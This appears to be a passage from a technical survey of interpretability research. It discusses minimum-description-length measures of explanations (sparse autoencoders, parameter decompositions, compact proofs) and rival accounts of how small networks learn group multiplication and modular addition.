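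Saul Kripke later gave an arithmetical version. His function "quus" adds two numbers if both are below 57 and otherwise gives 5. If researchers test a network only on numbers below 57, its answers support "plus" and "quus" equally. A language with + as a primitive gives "plus" a shorter description, but only a test on larger numbers would show how the network handles 60 + 60.

Goodman's own solution was to project entrenched predicates, meaning those that people have often used in successful predictions. "Green" has a long record of such use and "grue" has none. The priors learned from equations are a numerical version of entrenchment, with 161 equations or 4,080 expressions as the record.

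Entrenchment describes which predicates people trust, but it doesn't explain why past success should continue. It also counts against new concepts, even correct ones, because they have no record yet. A further problem for mechanism extraction is that the record comes from human science. A formula built from familiar operations is easier to read, but the network acquired its operations from its architecture and training data, which may favour quite different ones.

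## Measuring description length inside a network

Researchers can apply a preference for short descriptions before they have a formula or program to measure. To describe a trained network, they first have to divide it into parts, and several groups choose the parts by minimum description length. Some count the bits needed to describe the network's activations, while others count those needed for its weights or for a proof about its behaviour, and each count favours a different explanation.

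### Activations

The activations at one layer of a language model form a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers, few of which can be interpreted on their own. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that rewrites this vector as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large learned dictionary. A good feature is active when the input contains something recognisable, such as text in Arabic. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises active features.

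Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, treat an SAE as a two-part message. The sender transmits the dictionary once and then, for each vector, says which features are active and how strongly. If the dictionary has D features, L₀ of them are active and each strength takes B bits, a vector needs at most about

L₀ × (B + log₂ D) bits.

The cost of the dictionary itself does not grow with the data, so they leave it out.

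A larger dictionary usually needs fewer active features, but each one takes more bits to name. One published SAE for GPT-2, a language model from 2019, has 25,000 features, of which about 65 are active at a time. With seven-bit strengths, its description takes 1,405 bits per token, compared with 5,376 for the layer's 768 raw activations at the same precision. A dictionary at the opposite extreme has one entry for every possible text of 128 tokens, with only one active at a time. The paper puts this at 13,993 bits, but that figure multiplies B by log₂ D, whereas the formula above adds them and gives only about 2,006. The ordinary SAE's description is still shorter, though by much less, and the SAE is allowed some error. Ranking by sparsity alone would select the giant dictionary, which is just a list of memorised inputs.

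Ayonrinde and colleagues tried the criterion on images of handwritten digits. They trained SAEs of many widths, kept those with the same reconstruction error, and compared their bit counts. Narrow dictionaries contained dots and small fragments, and very wide ones contained nearly whole digits. The dictionary with the fewest bits contained pen strokes that several digits could share. This is encouraging, but the SAEs described images, not the inside of a network. Leaving the dictionary out of the bit count is also less safe for a dataset of 60,000 images. Including it at five bits per pixel would add about 65 bits per image for every thousand features, which would push the optimum towards a narrower dictionary.

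The same bit count gives a rule for feature splitting, in which a larger SAE replaces one feature with several narrower ones. Suppose two features, A and B, each occur in 10% of inputs. An SAE can store A and B, or split them into "A only", "B only" and "both". The table applies the paper's entropy formula to two cases.

| How often A and B occur together | Average active features: stored as A and B | Average active features: split | Bits: stored as A and B | Bits: split |
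|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of inputs (independent) | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.938 | 0.954 |
| 8% of inputs (strongly correlated) | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.938 | 0.685 |

Splitting always lowers the number of active features, so a sparsity penalty favours it, but description length favours it only if A and B occur together often enough.

This rule depends on coding each feature separately and ignoring correlations. A code that exploited the correlations would need the same number of bits for both dictionaries, because the features in either one determine the features in the other. Ayonrinde and colleagues code features separately because a person has to be able to understand each feature without checking all the others, and a dictionary of 25,000 features has over 300 million pairs. They call this requirement independent additivity. Without it, an unreadable compressed file could count as the best explanation.

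The number of active features and the description length can also favor different codes when one concept contains another. Suppose 10% of inputs mention an animal and half of those mention a bird. A standard SAE tends to learn "bird" and "animal other than a bird", which uses an average of 0.10 active features and 0.573 bits per input. A code that sends "animal" first, and says whether it is a bird only if there is an animal, uses 0.15 active features but 0.569 bits. The saving is tiny here, but Ayonrinde and colleagues show that the hierarchical code is always shorter. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) argues that ordinary dictionary learning inevitably splits hierarchies. So a wider SAE replacing "base64 text" with separate features for its digits and letters is weak evidence that the network lacks the broader concept.

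### Weights

A dictionary of features describes the values that pass through a network, but not the operations that produce them. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq et al., 2025) applies the MDL principle to the weights instead. Its method, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), treats all of a network's weights as one vector and splits it into a sum of components. A single component could hold all the weights involved in storing a fact, such as that the sky is blue, even if those weights are spread across neurons in several layers.

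APD has three aims. Faithfulness means that the components add up to the original weights. Minimality means that the network needs few components for any one input. Simplicity means that each component contains as little machinery as possible, measured by the rank of its matrices, which is the number of independent directions they use. A neuron-by-neuron description would be perfectly faithful, but it would be needlessly long, and many of its parts would do several unrelated things.

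For each input, APD uses gradients to estimate how much each component contributes to the output. It keeps the top few and trains them to reproduce the output alone. Braun and colleagues tested it on three toy networks with known mechanisms, including one that computes more functions than it has neurons and one that spreads each function over several layers. APD recovered the mechanisms with small errors. In some cases it also had to match hidden activations during training, because the components could otherwise produce the right output through a different computation than the network's.

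Each APD component is as large as the entire network, so the method needs too much memory for language models. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) introduced SPD, which uses rank-one pieces. A rank-one matrix reads its input along one direction and writes its output along one direction, so a 768-by-768 piece takes 1,536 numbers to store instead of 589,824. SPD also trains a second network to predict which pieces an input needs, and tests the predictions by removing random amounts of the other pieces.

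In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) extended SPD to a complete language model. Their method, VPD, adds an adversary that searches for the most damaging removals. The model has four layers and 67 million parameters, 28 million of them outside the token embeddings. VPD split its 24 weight matrices into 38,912 rank-one pieces. Only 9,972 of these stayed in use, and the model needed an average of 205 at each token position.

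The removals keep a decomposition from being a lookup table. Without them, it could have a separate piece for every training text, built to give the right output on that text and marked as unneeded everywhere else. Each input would then need only one piece. VPD rules this out by requiring the output to stay the same whichever unneeded pieces remain, in whole or in part. Pieces built for single texts would not meet this requirement, because they would interfere with one another.

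The requirement seems to prevent feature splitting. When Bushnaq and colleagues gave VPD between half and four times the original number of pieces, it always used between 6,500 and 7,000, by a slightly different count. In contrast, the number of features that transcoders used grew almost in proportion to their dictionary size. VPD's stable count is an advantage over SAEs, where someone has to choose the dictionary size.

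Being rank one turned out not to guarantee that a piece is simple, because two unrelated mechanisms can sometimes share a rank-one piece. VPD therefore also penalises pieces that are active often. The penalty for one piece active half the time is slightly larger than the combined penalty for two pieces each active a quarter of the time. The researchers reached this penalty mostly by trial and error, but they also derive it from description length. A rounding error in a frequently active piece affects more inputs, so that piece needs more bits of precision.

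VPD gives a short description for each input but not for the network as a whole. Each piece takes 1,536 or 3,840 numbers, so the 9,972 in use contain 15 to 38 million, roughly as many as the 28 million weights they describe. This count excludes the network that predicts which pieces an input needs. That network's published dimensions imply about 540 million parameters, eight times as many as the language model has.

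### How well the pieces hold up

The decomposed model had a prediction loss of 2.72 with every piece in place, against 2.71 for the original model. Its loss rose to 2.94 with only the needed pieces, a level the original had reached after about 12% of its training. The adversary did far more damage. The next table gives the KL divergence from the original model's predictions, which is 0 when the predictions are identical.

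| Steps of adversarial search | KL divergence |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

Guessing uniformly among the model's 50,277 tokens would give at most 10.8, assuming the values are in nats. So after 160 steps, the adversary can make the model much worse than random guessing by removing only pieces that VPD had marked as unneeded. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes the removal requirement as only partially satisfied.

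Bushnaq and colleagues want more robustness but not complete robustness, because a network may contain many inactive circuits that each add a little positive or negative noise, which mostly cancels. Even in a good decomposition, an adversary could remove all the negative contributions and keep the positive ones, so the noise no longer cancels. They try to prevent such fine-tuning by making the adversary use the same removals for a whole batch of texts. How much robustness is enough is an open question. It matters because the method is supposed to let researchers explain single inputs and then combine the explanations. If the pieces for two texts interfere, the combined explanation fails for both.

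More direct tests support some individual pieces. In one attention layer, two pieces together direct attention to recent tokens in several heads. Removing their interaction destroyed that attention in every head where it had been moderate or strong. RASP programs assign such an operation to a single head, which would be the wrong unit here. In another test, the researchers edited one piece so that the model would complete emoticons with the letter "o". The edit worked and disturbed unrelated text less than a standard fine-tuning method trained on 10 examples, but more than the same method trained on 947. They chose this behaviour because it seemed to involve few pieces.

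The researchers also object that VPD minimises the description length of the weights a computation uses, which they call "merely a proxy" for their real target, the description length of the computation itself. The two differ because of the nonlinear functions between the weights. If one piece sends 3 to a ReLU neuron and another sends −2, the neuron outputs 1, but the two pieces on their own would give 3 and 0. Two simple pieces can therefore interact in ways that can't be predicted from either one alone, and about 200 are active at once. The researchers graphed how strongly the pieces influence one another, but nobody can calculate the model's output from such a graph. In their early analysis, the interactions looked simpler than the worst case. They know of no general way to measure how simple a piece's computation is.

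Two related methods change what is counted. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (2026) looks only for the pieces that a chosen set of inputs uses, which takes much less computing power. The other method, which *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) summarises, decomposes the gradients for individual inputs rather than the weights.

### Proofs

A description of a network should make it easier to predict what the network does. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) measure this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They use an explanation to prove that a network reaches at least a certain accuracy, then measure the proof's length and the accuracy it guarantees.

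They trained 151 small transformers, each from a different random start, to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each network has one attention head and no MLP, and all of them work in much the same way. The head attends more to larger numbers, with each step up multiplying the attention by about 3.4, and it copies the numbers it attends to.

Running all 64⁴ inputs, about 17 million, proves the accuracy without any knowledge of the mechanism. A shorter proof splits the network into its separate paths and uses a convexity theorem. Suppose the input is 50, 20, 7, 31. If the network is right on every sequence made from 50, 31 and 20, and on every sequence made from 50, 31 and 7, then it must be right on this one too, so the proof only has to check sequences with at most three different numbers. Even shorter proofs use more of the mechanism, and may replace the table of attention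 scores with a rank-one approximation, for example, or treat all numbers well below the maximum as a single worst case.

| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| run every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% | 2³⁰ |
| at most three different numbers ("cubic") | 2²⁵ | 95.3% | 2¹⁴ |
| "sub-cubic" | 2²¹ | 70.2% | 2¹³ |
| sub-cubic, with a cheaper treatment of attention | 2²¹ | 31.6% | 2¹² |

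Unexplained dimensionality is the number of values someone would still have to look up to know the network's behaviour fully, if the proof's assumptions about its structure were correct. Without any explanation, that is 64 output scores for each of 64⁴ inputs, or 2³⁰ values. Splitting the network into paths reduces this to about 12,800, the total number of entries in five tables.

The network has only 8,320 weights, so a list of them is a shorter description than those tables. But the list alone offers no quicker way to check the accuracy than running every input. A short description therefore doesn't guarantee a short proof, which needs a description that someone can reason with.

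Gross and colleagues compared 102 proof strategies on all 151 networks. Shorter proofs tended to leave fewer dimensions unexplained, and they gave weaker guarantees. The link between length and unexplained dimensions rests mainly on large differences between the three types of proof. Among the published examples of the sub-cubic type, which accounts for 100 of the strategies, proofs with fewer unexplained dimensions do not reliably use fewer operations.

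The quality of the explanation also affects the guarantee. Some proofs assume that the table of attention scores has rank one, which is nearly true for these networks. Among proofs of the same length, the guarantee was higher in networks where this assumption was more accurate. In the type of proof with the clearest trend, the accuracy of the assumption accounted for 41% of the variation in the guarantee.

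A proof has to cover the worst case for everything it leaves unexplained, much as VPD does with its adversary. The table of attention scores is a product of several matrices, and replacing the whole table with a rank-one approximation causes little error. But if the proof approximates each matrix separately, it has to allow for the errors combining in the worst possible way. The resulting bound is orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which makes the accuracy guarantee useless. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short reason why such errors cancel. If so, a correct explanation of a larger network might still not yield a short proof.

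This measure also has primitives. The proof length counts the operations a computer performs on the weights, but not the mathematical argument that justifies them. The convexity theorem therefore adds nothing to the length, just as XOR needs no construction in a language that includes it. Without the theorem, the same understanding of the network would give a much longer proof.

*Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) extended the approach to an MLP, and *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) used it to check an explanation of networks trained on group multiplication. People wrote the proofs in this earlier work by hand, and *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) identifies this as the main obstacle to applying the approach to larger models.

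### Whole explanations

An SAE feature or a rank-one piece becomes an explanation only when someone says what it does and how it connects to the rest of the network. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (Gauderis, Dooms et al., 2026) proposes a description length for the complete explanation. It treats a network as a diagram of boxes and wires, where each box stands for a function. An explanation must be compositional, meaning that the explanations of the boxes, joined according to the wiring, account for the behaviour of the whole network.

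Gauderis and colleagues start from the two-part code, with the explanation as the hypothesis and the network's behaviour as the data. In ordinary model selection, the two parts trade off against each other because the data are noisy. A trained network can be run exactly, so they instead set a limit on the error and look for the shortest explanation within it.

The length of an explanation can be divided into representation complexity and interpretation complexity. Representation complexity is the number of bits needed to specify a diagram's wiring and the contents of its boxes. Interpretation complexity is the number needed to connect those contents to ideas a reader already has, so it varies by reader. Rearranging the diagram improves the explanation only if it saves at least as many bits of representation as it adds in interpretation.

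Their one numerical example is a linear classifier that takes 64 inputs and identifies an animal and its colour. Each parameter adds 8 bits to the description length, and each box or wire adds 16.

| Diagram | Boxes and wires | Parameters | Total bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| one matrix for everything | 3 | 256 | 2,096 |
| a shared stage feeding both answers | 10 | 208 | 1,824 |
| the shared stage feeds only the animal answer | 9 | 200 | 1,744 |

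The last diagram is the shortest of the three and also shows that the classifier determines the colour separately. The paper notes that the specific number of bits assigned to each part matters less than which diagram is shorter, but changing those numbers can also change which diagram is shortest. If each box or wire took 75 bits, the single matrix would be the shortest.

The same count would also favour merging two matrices that the example keeps separate. The animal answer passes through both in a row, and in a linear classifier they are equivalent to a single smaller one. Merging them would leave seven boxes and wires and 128 parameters, for a total of 1,136 bits. The result would compute the same function but omit an intermediate stage of the original network, and a limit on errors in the final output would not prevent this. Gauderis and colleagues therefore define a stricter form of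 faithfulness, under which an explanation must allow someone to reconstruct each part it describes. This protects the stage only if the explanation is of the original diagram rather than the merged one.

They also prove that shortening the representation always improves the explanation if the code gives shorter descriptions to diagrams that are easier to interpret. The proof is sound, but the hard part is designing such a code, because the designer has to know in advance what people find simple, as with the priors learned from physics equations. Gauderis and colleagues acknowledge that the code in their example does not meet this condition, and measuring interpretation complexity remains largely unexplored.

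### Simplicity as one virtue among several

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, draw on the philosophy of science to ask what else makes an explanation good. They distinguish three kinds of simplicity, measuring parsimony by the number of entities in an explanation, conciseness by its length in bits, and complexity by its Kolmogorov complexity. The number of active features in an SAE measures parsimony, so the move to MDL replaced parsimony with conciseness. Ayonrinde and Jaburi credit that move with solving three problems, including unwanted feature splitting and the choice of dictionary size. This claim goes further than the evidence, which comes from a toy model and a set of digit images. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also regard the right definition of simplicity as an open problem.

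Their other virtues include accuracy, internal consistency, unification (accounting for many observations together) and an appeal to general laws. They consider two further virtues, fruitfulness and being hard to vary, as important as simplicity when choosing between explanations. A fruitful explanation succeeds on data that nobody had when it was devised. Being hard to vary, an idea from the physicist David Deutsch, means that nobody can patch the explanation to fit awkward results without making it worse.

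These virtues are not all independent of description length. Ayonrinde and Jaburi define an explanation as hard to vary if no small edit increases

log(probability of the data under the explanation) − (complexity of the explanation).

If complexity is measured in bits and the logarithm has base 2, this is the negative of the two-part description length. The test therefore has the same problem described in the last section. Adding a primitive to the language can shorten the description of a patch and make an explanation easy to vary.

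Fruitfulness, by contrast, depends only on what an explanation predicts. For example, testing 60 + 60 distinguishes "plus" from "quus" whichever language describes them.

Unification can also be a reason to choose a longer explanation of a single behaviour over the shortest one. Ayonrinde and Jaburi criticise much of the work on circuits for explaining one task at a time and giving no credit for parts that several tasks share. Explaining one copying task with an induction head may take a longer description than a special rule would. But language models use induction heads in many tasks, so a single description of the head can be reused in all of those explanations.

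## Competing accounts of networks trained on group multiplication

In 2023 and 2024, two research teams trained the same kind of small network to combine permutations and reached different conclusions about the algorithm it learned. One team described the algorithm in terms of matrices and the other in terms of sets called cosets, both standard tools for studying permutations. The main task has only 14,400 possible inputs, so a lack of data can't explain the disagreement.

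### Permutations, cosets and representations

There are six ways to rearrange three cards in places 1, 2 and 3, including the one that moves nothing. Doing one rearrangement after another always gives one of the six, and each has an inverse that undoes it. These properties make the six rearrangements, or permutations, a group called S₃. The order matters, because swapping the cards in places 1 and 2 and then those in places 2 and 3 gives a different result from doing the same swaps in the opposite order.

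A subgroup is a smaller group inside a group. In S₃, "do nothing" and "swap places 1 and 2" form a subgroup, because they are the permutations that leave the card at place 3 alone. A subgroup divides the group into sets of equal size, called cosets. Sorting the six permutations by where they move the card at place 3 gives three pairs, the left cosets. Sorting them by which card they bring to place 3 gives the right cosets. The subgroup is one of the three pairs in both cases, but the other two pairs differ.

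A representation assigns a matrix to every permutation, so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix of the combined permutation. S₃ can be pictured as the permutations of the corners of an equilateral triangle centered at the origin. Each permutation rotates or reflects the triangle, so a 2×2 matrix can carry it out. A simpler representation, the sign, assigns 1 to "even" permutations, which are made of an even number of swaps, and −1 to "odd" ones. The trivial representation assigns 1 to every permutation. These three are irreducible, meaning they don't break down into smaller representations.

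The trace of a matrix is the sum of its diagonal entries. In the triangle representation it is largest, at 2, for the permutation that moves nothing. It is 0 for a swap and −1 for either of the two rotations.

The main experiments used S₅, the group of 120 permutations of five cards. The network receives two permutations, x and y, and must output xy, which means applying y first and then x. Each hidden neuron adds a number that depends on x to a number that depends on y, and applies a ReLU. The output weights turn the neurons' activations into a score for each of the 120 possible answers.

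### Matrices

*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) proposed that the network looks up the matrices ρ(x) and ρ(y) for some representation ρ and multiplies them to get ρ(xy). It then scores each candidate answer c by the trace of ρ(xy)ρ(c⁻¹), where c⁻¹ is the permutation that undoes c. If c is the right answer, this product is the identity matrix, which has the largest trace.

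The sign representation and the "standard" representation dominated their main S₅ network. The standard representation, the S₅ counterpart of the triangle, consists of 4×4 matrices that permute five evenly spaced points in four-dimensional space. The two accounted for practically all of the input embeddings, and a combination of their traces explained 84.8% of the variation in the scores. Of the 128 neurons, seven belonged to the sign representation, 119 belonged to the standard representation, and two were always off.

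The researchers also removed parts of the hidden activations. Removing the part that matched the standard matrix of xy raised the loss from about 0.000002 to 7.55, which is worse than random guessing. Removing the parts that matched x or y alone changed nothing.

They could also read the matrices of xy out of the hidden layer almost exactly, but this is weaker evidence than it sounds. They first projected the activations onto the space spanned by the 16 entries of those matrices, then changed coordinates. If the projected activations span that space, some change of coordinates will give the exact matrices, however the network produced the activations.

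The same account fitted networks trained on seven different groups, although the representations the networks learned varied with the random seed. *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, still describes such networks this way.

### Cosets

In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2024) rebuilt the setup for S₅ and S₆. They also noticed early on that activations concentrated on particular representations, but when they plotted what one neuron received from x, they found only a few values, each shared by a whole coset of a 20-member subgroup. They then searched all 156 subgroups of S₅ and all 1,455 of S₆ for the one whose cosets best explained each neuron. Across 228 networks, over 99.2% of neurons met the paper's threshold for concentration on cosets, and most of these were almost perfectly constant on each coset.

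The simplest case is a sign neuron, which computes ReLU(sign(x) − sign(y)). If x is even and y is odd, it outputs 2. If x is odd and y is even, the difference is −2, which the ReLU turns into 0. If the signs match, the output is also 0. A positive output therefore means that xy is odd, but there is still a one-in-three chance that xy is odd when the output is 0.

Most neurons work with larger numbers of cosets. One of the paper's examples tests whether xy moves the card at place 5 to place 1. Suppose that y moves this card to place q, and that x moves whatever is at place p to place 1. Then xy moves the card from 5 to 1 exactly when p = q. The neuron adds one number for p and one for q:

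| Place | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value from x, if p is this place | 4 | 2 | 0 | −2 | −4 |
| Value from y, if q is this place | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

The sum is 2(q − p), which is zero only if the places match. Of the 25 equally common combinations, ten give a positive sum and activate the neuron. It stays inactive for the other 15, five of which are matches. As with the sign neuron, activity rules something out, here a match, while inactivity is ambiguous. A partner neuron with all its signs reversed would activate for the other ten mismatches, and together the two would compute |2(q − p)|.

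There are 25 such tests, one for each pair of starting place and destination. An active neuron rules out the 24 permutations that make the move it tests for, and the output weights lower those permutations' scores relative to the rest. The network outputs the permutation that no neuron rules out.

### Why the activations fit both accounts

The positions of the triangle's three corners along any line through the origin sum to zero. With a suitable direction and scale, they can be any three numbers with that sum. The same holds for the five points of the standard representation. The values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 sum to zero, so they are the positions of those five points along some line.

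The number that the neuron receives from x is therefore a weighted sum of the entries of x's standard matrix, and it is also constant on cosets. A researcher who measures how much of it belongs to each representation will find a perfect match with the standard one, and sorting it by coset will also give a perfect match. If the values were 5, 3, 1, −1 and −3, the cosets would fit just as well, but the values would no longer sum to zero, so the neuron would also contain some of the trivial representation.

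Stander and colleagues accept that the networks' activations concentrate on representations, but they found no sign of matrix multiplication except for the 1×1 sign matrices. They give several reasons for preferring cosets. The matrix account doesn't predict that neurons will be constant on cosets. S₅ has seven irreducible representations but far more subgroups, so the two descriptions can't be equivalent. For one subgroup, the same coset circuit appeared in different representations in different runs, and these would count as different circuits under the matrix account. Neurons tied to the same coset had similar output weights, with an average correlation of 81.4%, while the correlation was about zero for neurons that shared only a type of subgroup, and often a representation.

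The constancy on cosets is the most persuasive of these, because multiplying matrices does not obviously require it. It shows that the matrix account is incomplete, but not that representations are irrelevant.

### Tests that both algorithms pass

Stander and colleagues went beyond correlations by changing the networks and checking whether the results agreed with the coset account. For example, the numbers from x and y have to cancel for the right inputs under this account, so reversing the sign of one but not the other should destroy the network's accuracy. Replacing the ReLU with an absolute value should help, because a single neuron could then detect mismatches in both directions. Both predictions held, and the researchers regard the second as a strange property that doesn't follow from the matrix account.

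In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues repeated these tests on networks that add numbers modulo 53. Since 53 is prime, this group's only subgroups are itself and the one containing only 0, so these networks cannot be using cosets in the same sense.

| Change to the network | Accuracy on S₅ | Accuracy on addition modulo 53 |
|---|---|---|
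| none | 99.99% | 99.55% |
| exchange the two input embeddings | 1% | 3.85% |
| reverse the sign of one input | 0% | 0% |
| reverse the sign of both inputs | 100% | 99.69% |
| absolute value instead of ReLU | 100% | 99.88% |
| add noise with mean 1 | 88% | 49.8% |
| add noise with mean −1 | 98% | 83.17% |

Every change had the same kind of effect, so passing the tests is only weak evidence for cosets. Wu and colleagues also have a simpler explanation for why replacing ReLU with the absolute value lowers the loss. ReLU(z) equals (z + |z|)/2, and in the circuits they describe, the z/2 terms cancel across neurons. Using |z| therefore roughly doubles all the scores, which lowers the loss of any network that is already accurate.

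The tests were interventions that could have refuted the coset account, but they can't support it over a rival account that makes the same predictions.

### An account that combines the two

Wu and colleagues found that, in all the networks they examined, each neuron draws on a single representation, as Chughtai and colleagues reported, and is constant on cosets, as Stander and colleagues reported. Neither property implies the other. The trace of the standard matrix, for example, comes from a single representation but isn't constant on cosets. Together the two properties imply that the neuron's values are the positions, along some line, of a finite set of points that the representation permutes, like the corners of the triangle. Wu and colleagues call such a set a ρ-set.

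They also describe how the neurons work together, which the earlier accounts left vague. In a complete circuit for the standard representation, there is a neuron for each of the 25 tests, and all of them use the same line. The coset example above already has the right form, so we can use its values to see why the circuit works. Write v₁, …, v₅ for 4, 2, 0, −2, −4. Apart from a constant shared by all answers, a candidate c loses

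ReLU(v_p − v_q)

for each of the five starting places. Here q is the place to which y moves the card, and p is the place from which x would have to collect it to complete the move that c makes. If c = xy, then p = q every time and nothing is lost. If c is wrong, the p's are the same five places in a different order. The differences v_p − v_q then sum to zero without all being zero, so at least one is positive and c loses at least 2 points.

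This argument works only if all the neurons share the same five values. If each neuron had its own values, every difference for a wrong answer could be negative, and the ReLUs would turn them all into zeros. The coset account could avoid this if each neuron had a partner with reversed signs, but that would take 50 neurons instead of 25.

The combined account also explains a result that had puzzled Chughtai and colleagues. S₅ has two four-dimensional representations, the standard one and the standard one multiplied by the sign of the permutation, and networks learned the standard one much more often. Its smallest ρ-set has five points, so a complete circuit needs 25 neurons. The other's has ten points, so a complete circuit needs 100. The size of the smallest ρ-set correctly ranks all the representations by how often networks learn them, but their dimension does not.

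Wu and colleagues then used Gross and colleagues' compact proofs to see how much accuracy each explanation could guarantee. They trained 100 networks on S₅:

| Basis of the proof | Average guaranteed accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| run every input | 100% | 2.20 s |
| cosets | 0% | not reported |
| ρ-sets | 50.4% | 0.75 s |

Wu and colleagues obtained no useful guarantee from either earlier account alone. The matrix account treats the ReLU step as a black box, so it offers no shortcut for checking that step. The coset account leaves many of the weights unspecified, so a proof has to assume the worst case for them. A guarantee of 0% doesn't show that an explanation is false, and Wu and colleagues allow that their coset proof may have been needlessly pessimistic.

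The average was 50.4% because the ρ-set proof guaranteed nearly 100% for about half the networks and nothing for most of the others. The failed proofs led the researchers to find specific departures from their account in 45 of the 100 networks. Some of these networks had neurons that did not share a line, and these tended to have higher losses and larger weights. Others lacked some of the required neurons. Both earlier descriptions of single neurons are therefore true of all 100 networks, but the account that explains how the neurons produce the answer is true of only about half.

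*Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves that, for any finite group, training drives each neuron towards a single irreducible representation or a closely related pair. The proof covers a simplified network whose neurons square their inputs, and uses an approximation of the loss early in training. It yields the rank-one weights and the relation between input and output weights that Wu and colleagues observed. But it doesn't require the values to come from a finite set of points, so it explains why each neuron learns one representation but not why neurons are constant on cosets.

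### The clock and the pizza

A similar dispute arose over addition modulo n, in which numbers wrap around as hours do on a clock. Neel Nanda and colleagues reported in 2023 that a transformer solves this task by placing each number at an angle on a circle, adding the angles and reading off the result. This is a special case of Chughtai and colleagues' account, in which the matrices are 2×2 rotations. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) calls this algorithm the "clock" and describes an alternative, the "pizza".

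The pizza algorithm averages the two points instead of adding their angles. On a 12-hour clock face, the midpoint of 1 and 3 lies in the direction of 2. The midpoint of 12 and 4 lies in the same direction but closer to the centre. The midpoint of 7 and 9 lies in the direction of 8, opposite 2. All three pairs sum to 4 modulo 12, so a midpoint anywhere on the line through 2 and 8 means the answer is 4.

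For a circle on which neighbouring numbers are an angle w apart, the algorithms give a candidate answer c these scores:

- Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))
- Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre. For opposite numbers such as 5 and 11, the midpoint is the centre, so the factor is zero and the algorithm can't determine their sum. Networks compensate by using several circles with different spacings. In one network, accuracy was 32.8% with a single circle and 91.4% with three.

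The clock algorithm adds angles, which requires multiplication that attention can provide, while the pizza algorithm needs only absolute values, which ReLUs compute easily. Zhong and colleagues compared a standard transformer with one whose attention was fixed and uniform. In the fixed-attention network, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the scores from a single circle, and the clock formula about 75%. Across many networks with gradually stronger attention, their measures changed from pizza-like to clock-like fairly abruptly. In this case, the operations that an architecture makes easy seem to influence the algorithm itself, as well as its description.

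*On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025) disputes that these are different algorithms. The researchers examined the sums that enter the first layer of neurons, including those in a "clock" network that Zhong and colleagues had published. If attention had already added the angles, these sums would trace a circle. Instead they filled a disc, as in the pizza networks, and the pattern held across hundreds of newly trained networks. The paper concludes that the clock does not occur naturally.

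This is good evidence against the clock's middle step, but it doesn't by itself explain why the networks' scores behave so differently, because networks can start from the same disc and process it differently later. Zhong and colleagues' measure of this difference runs from 0 to 1 and is high when the distance between a and b hardly affects the correct answer's score. It was 0.17 for the fixed-attention network and 0.85 for the standard one.

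### The approximate Chinese Remainder account

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja et al., 2025) places both algorithms under one broader description. This description starts from the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders. If a number below 91 leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. Each remainder picks out a coset, and the answer is the element the cosets share.

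The theorem requires a modulus with suitable factors, but networks also learn addition modulo primes such as 59. McCracken and colleagues therefore introduce approximate cosets. For example, a neuron might follow a cosine that completes 11 cycles over the full range of numbers. Modulo 66, the numbers with the same remainder on division by 6 form an exact coset, and the neuron takes the same value on all of them. Modulo 67, its values at 0, 6, 12 and 18 are about 1, 0.996, 0.98 and 0.96, which are similar but not equal. An approximate coset is a run of equally spaced numbers on which the neuron takes similar values, with a spacing that depends on the neuron's frequency. In the proposed algorithm, neurons of several frequencies each narrow the answer to an approximate coset, and the output combines their results.

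This account is broader than the clock and the pizza, so it fits more networks but rules out less, whereas Wu and colleagues' account is narrower than the two it combines. The broader account defines an approximate coset as anything from a run of three numbers to the entire group. Every cosine is positive along some run, so neurons that follow cosines are almost automatically active on approximate cosets. It is more informative that replacing neurons with fitted cosines preserved accuracy across many architectures and training settings, and this finding does not depend on the Chinese Remainder Theorem.

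The account does make a prediction about the number of frequencies. McCracken and colleagues proved that m randomly chosen frequencies are enough, with probability at least ρ (here just a number), for the right answer to lead every other by more than a fraction δ of its score if

m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1).

For a 90% chance of a 10% lead, this gives five frequencies for n = 59 and nine for n = 5,900. The number of frequencies in trained networks did grow roughly with the logarithm of n, except in networks with a single hidden layer and no learned embedding. Those networks learn about n/2 frequencies, and the researchers don't know why. The proof uses only sums of cosines, so it doesn't depend on cosets.

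A more specific test of the coset idea is whether networks prefer exact cosets when they exist. Modulo 66, all the architectures favoured frequencies that produce exact cosets, which supports the idea. But networks often learned only one such frequency alongside others, and identifying the answer with the Chinese Remainder Theorem would require several exact cosets. The researchers also found no meaningful difference between neurons with exact-coset frequencies and the rest.

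The broad description also omits details that the narrower ones provide. A single circle fails on opposite numbers under the pizza formula but not under the clock formula, so a template that covers both can't be used to predict whether it will fail.

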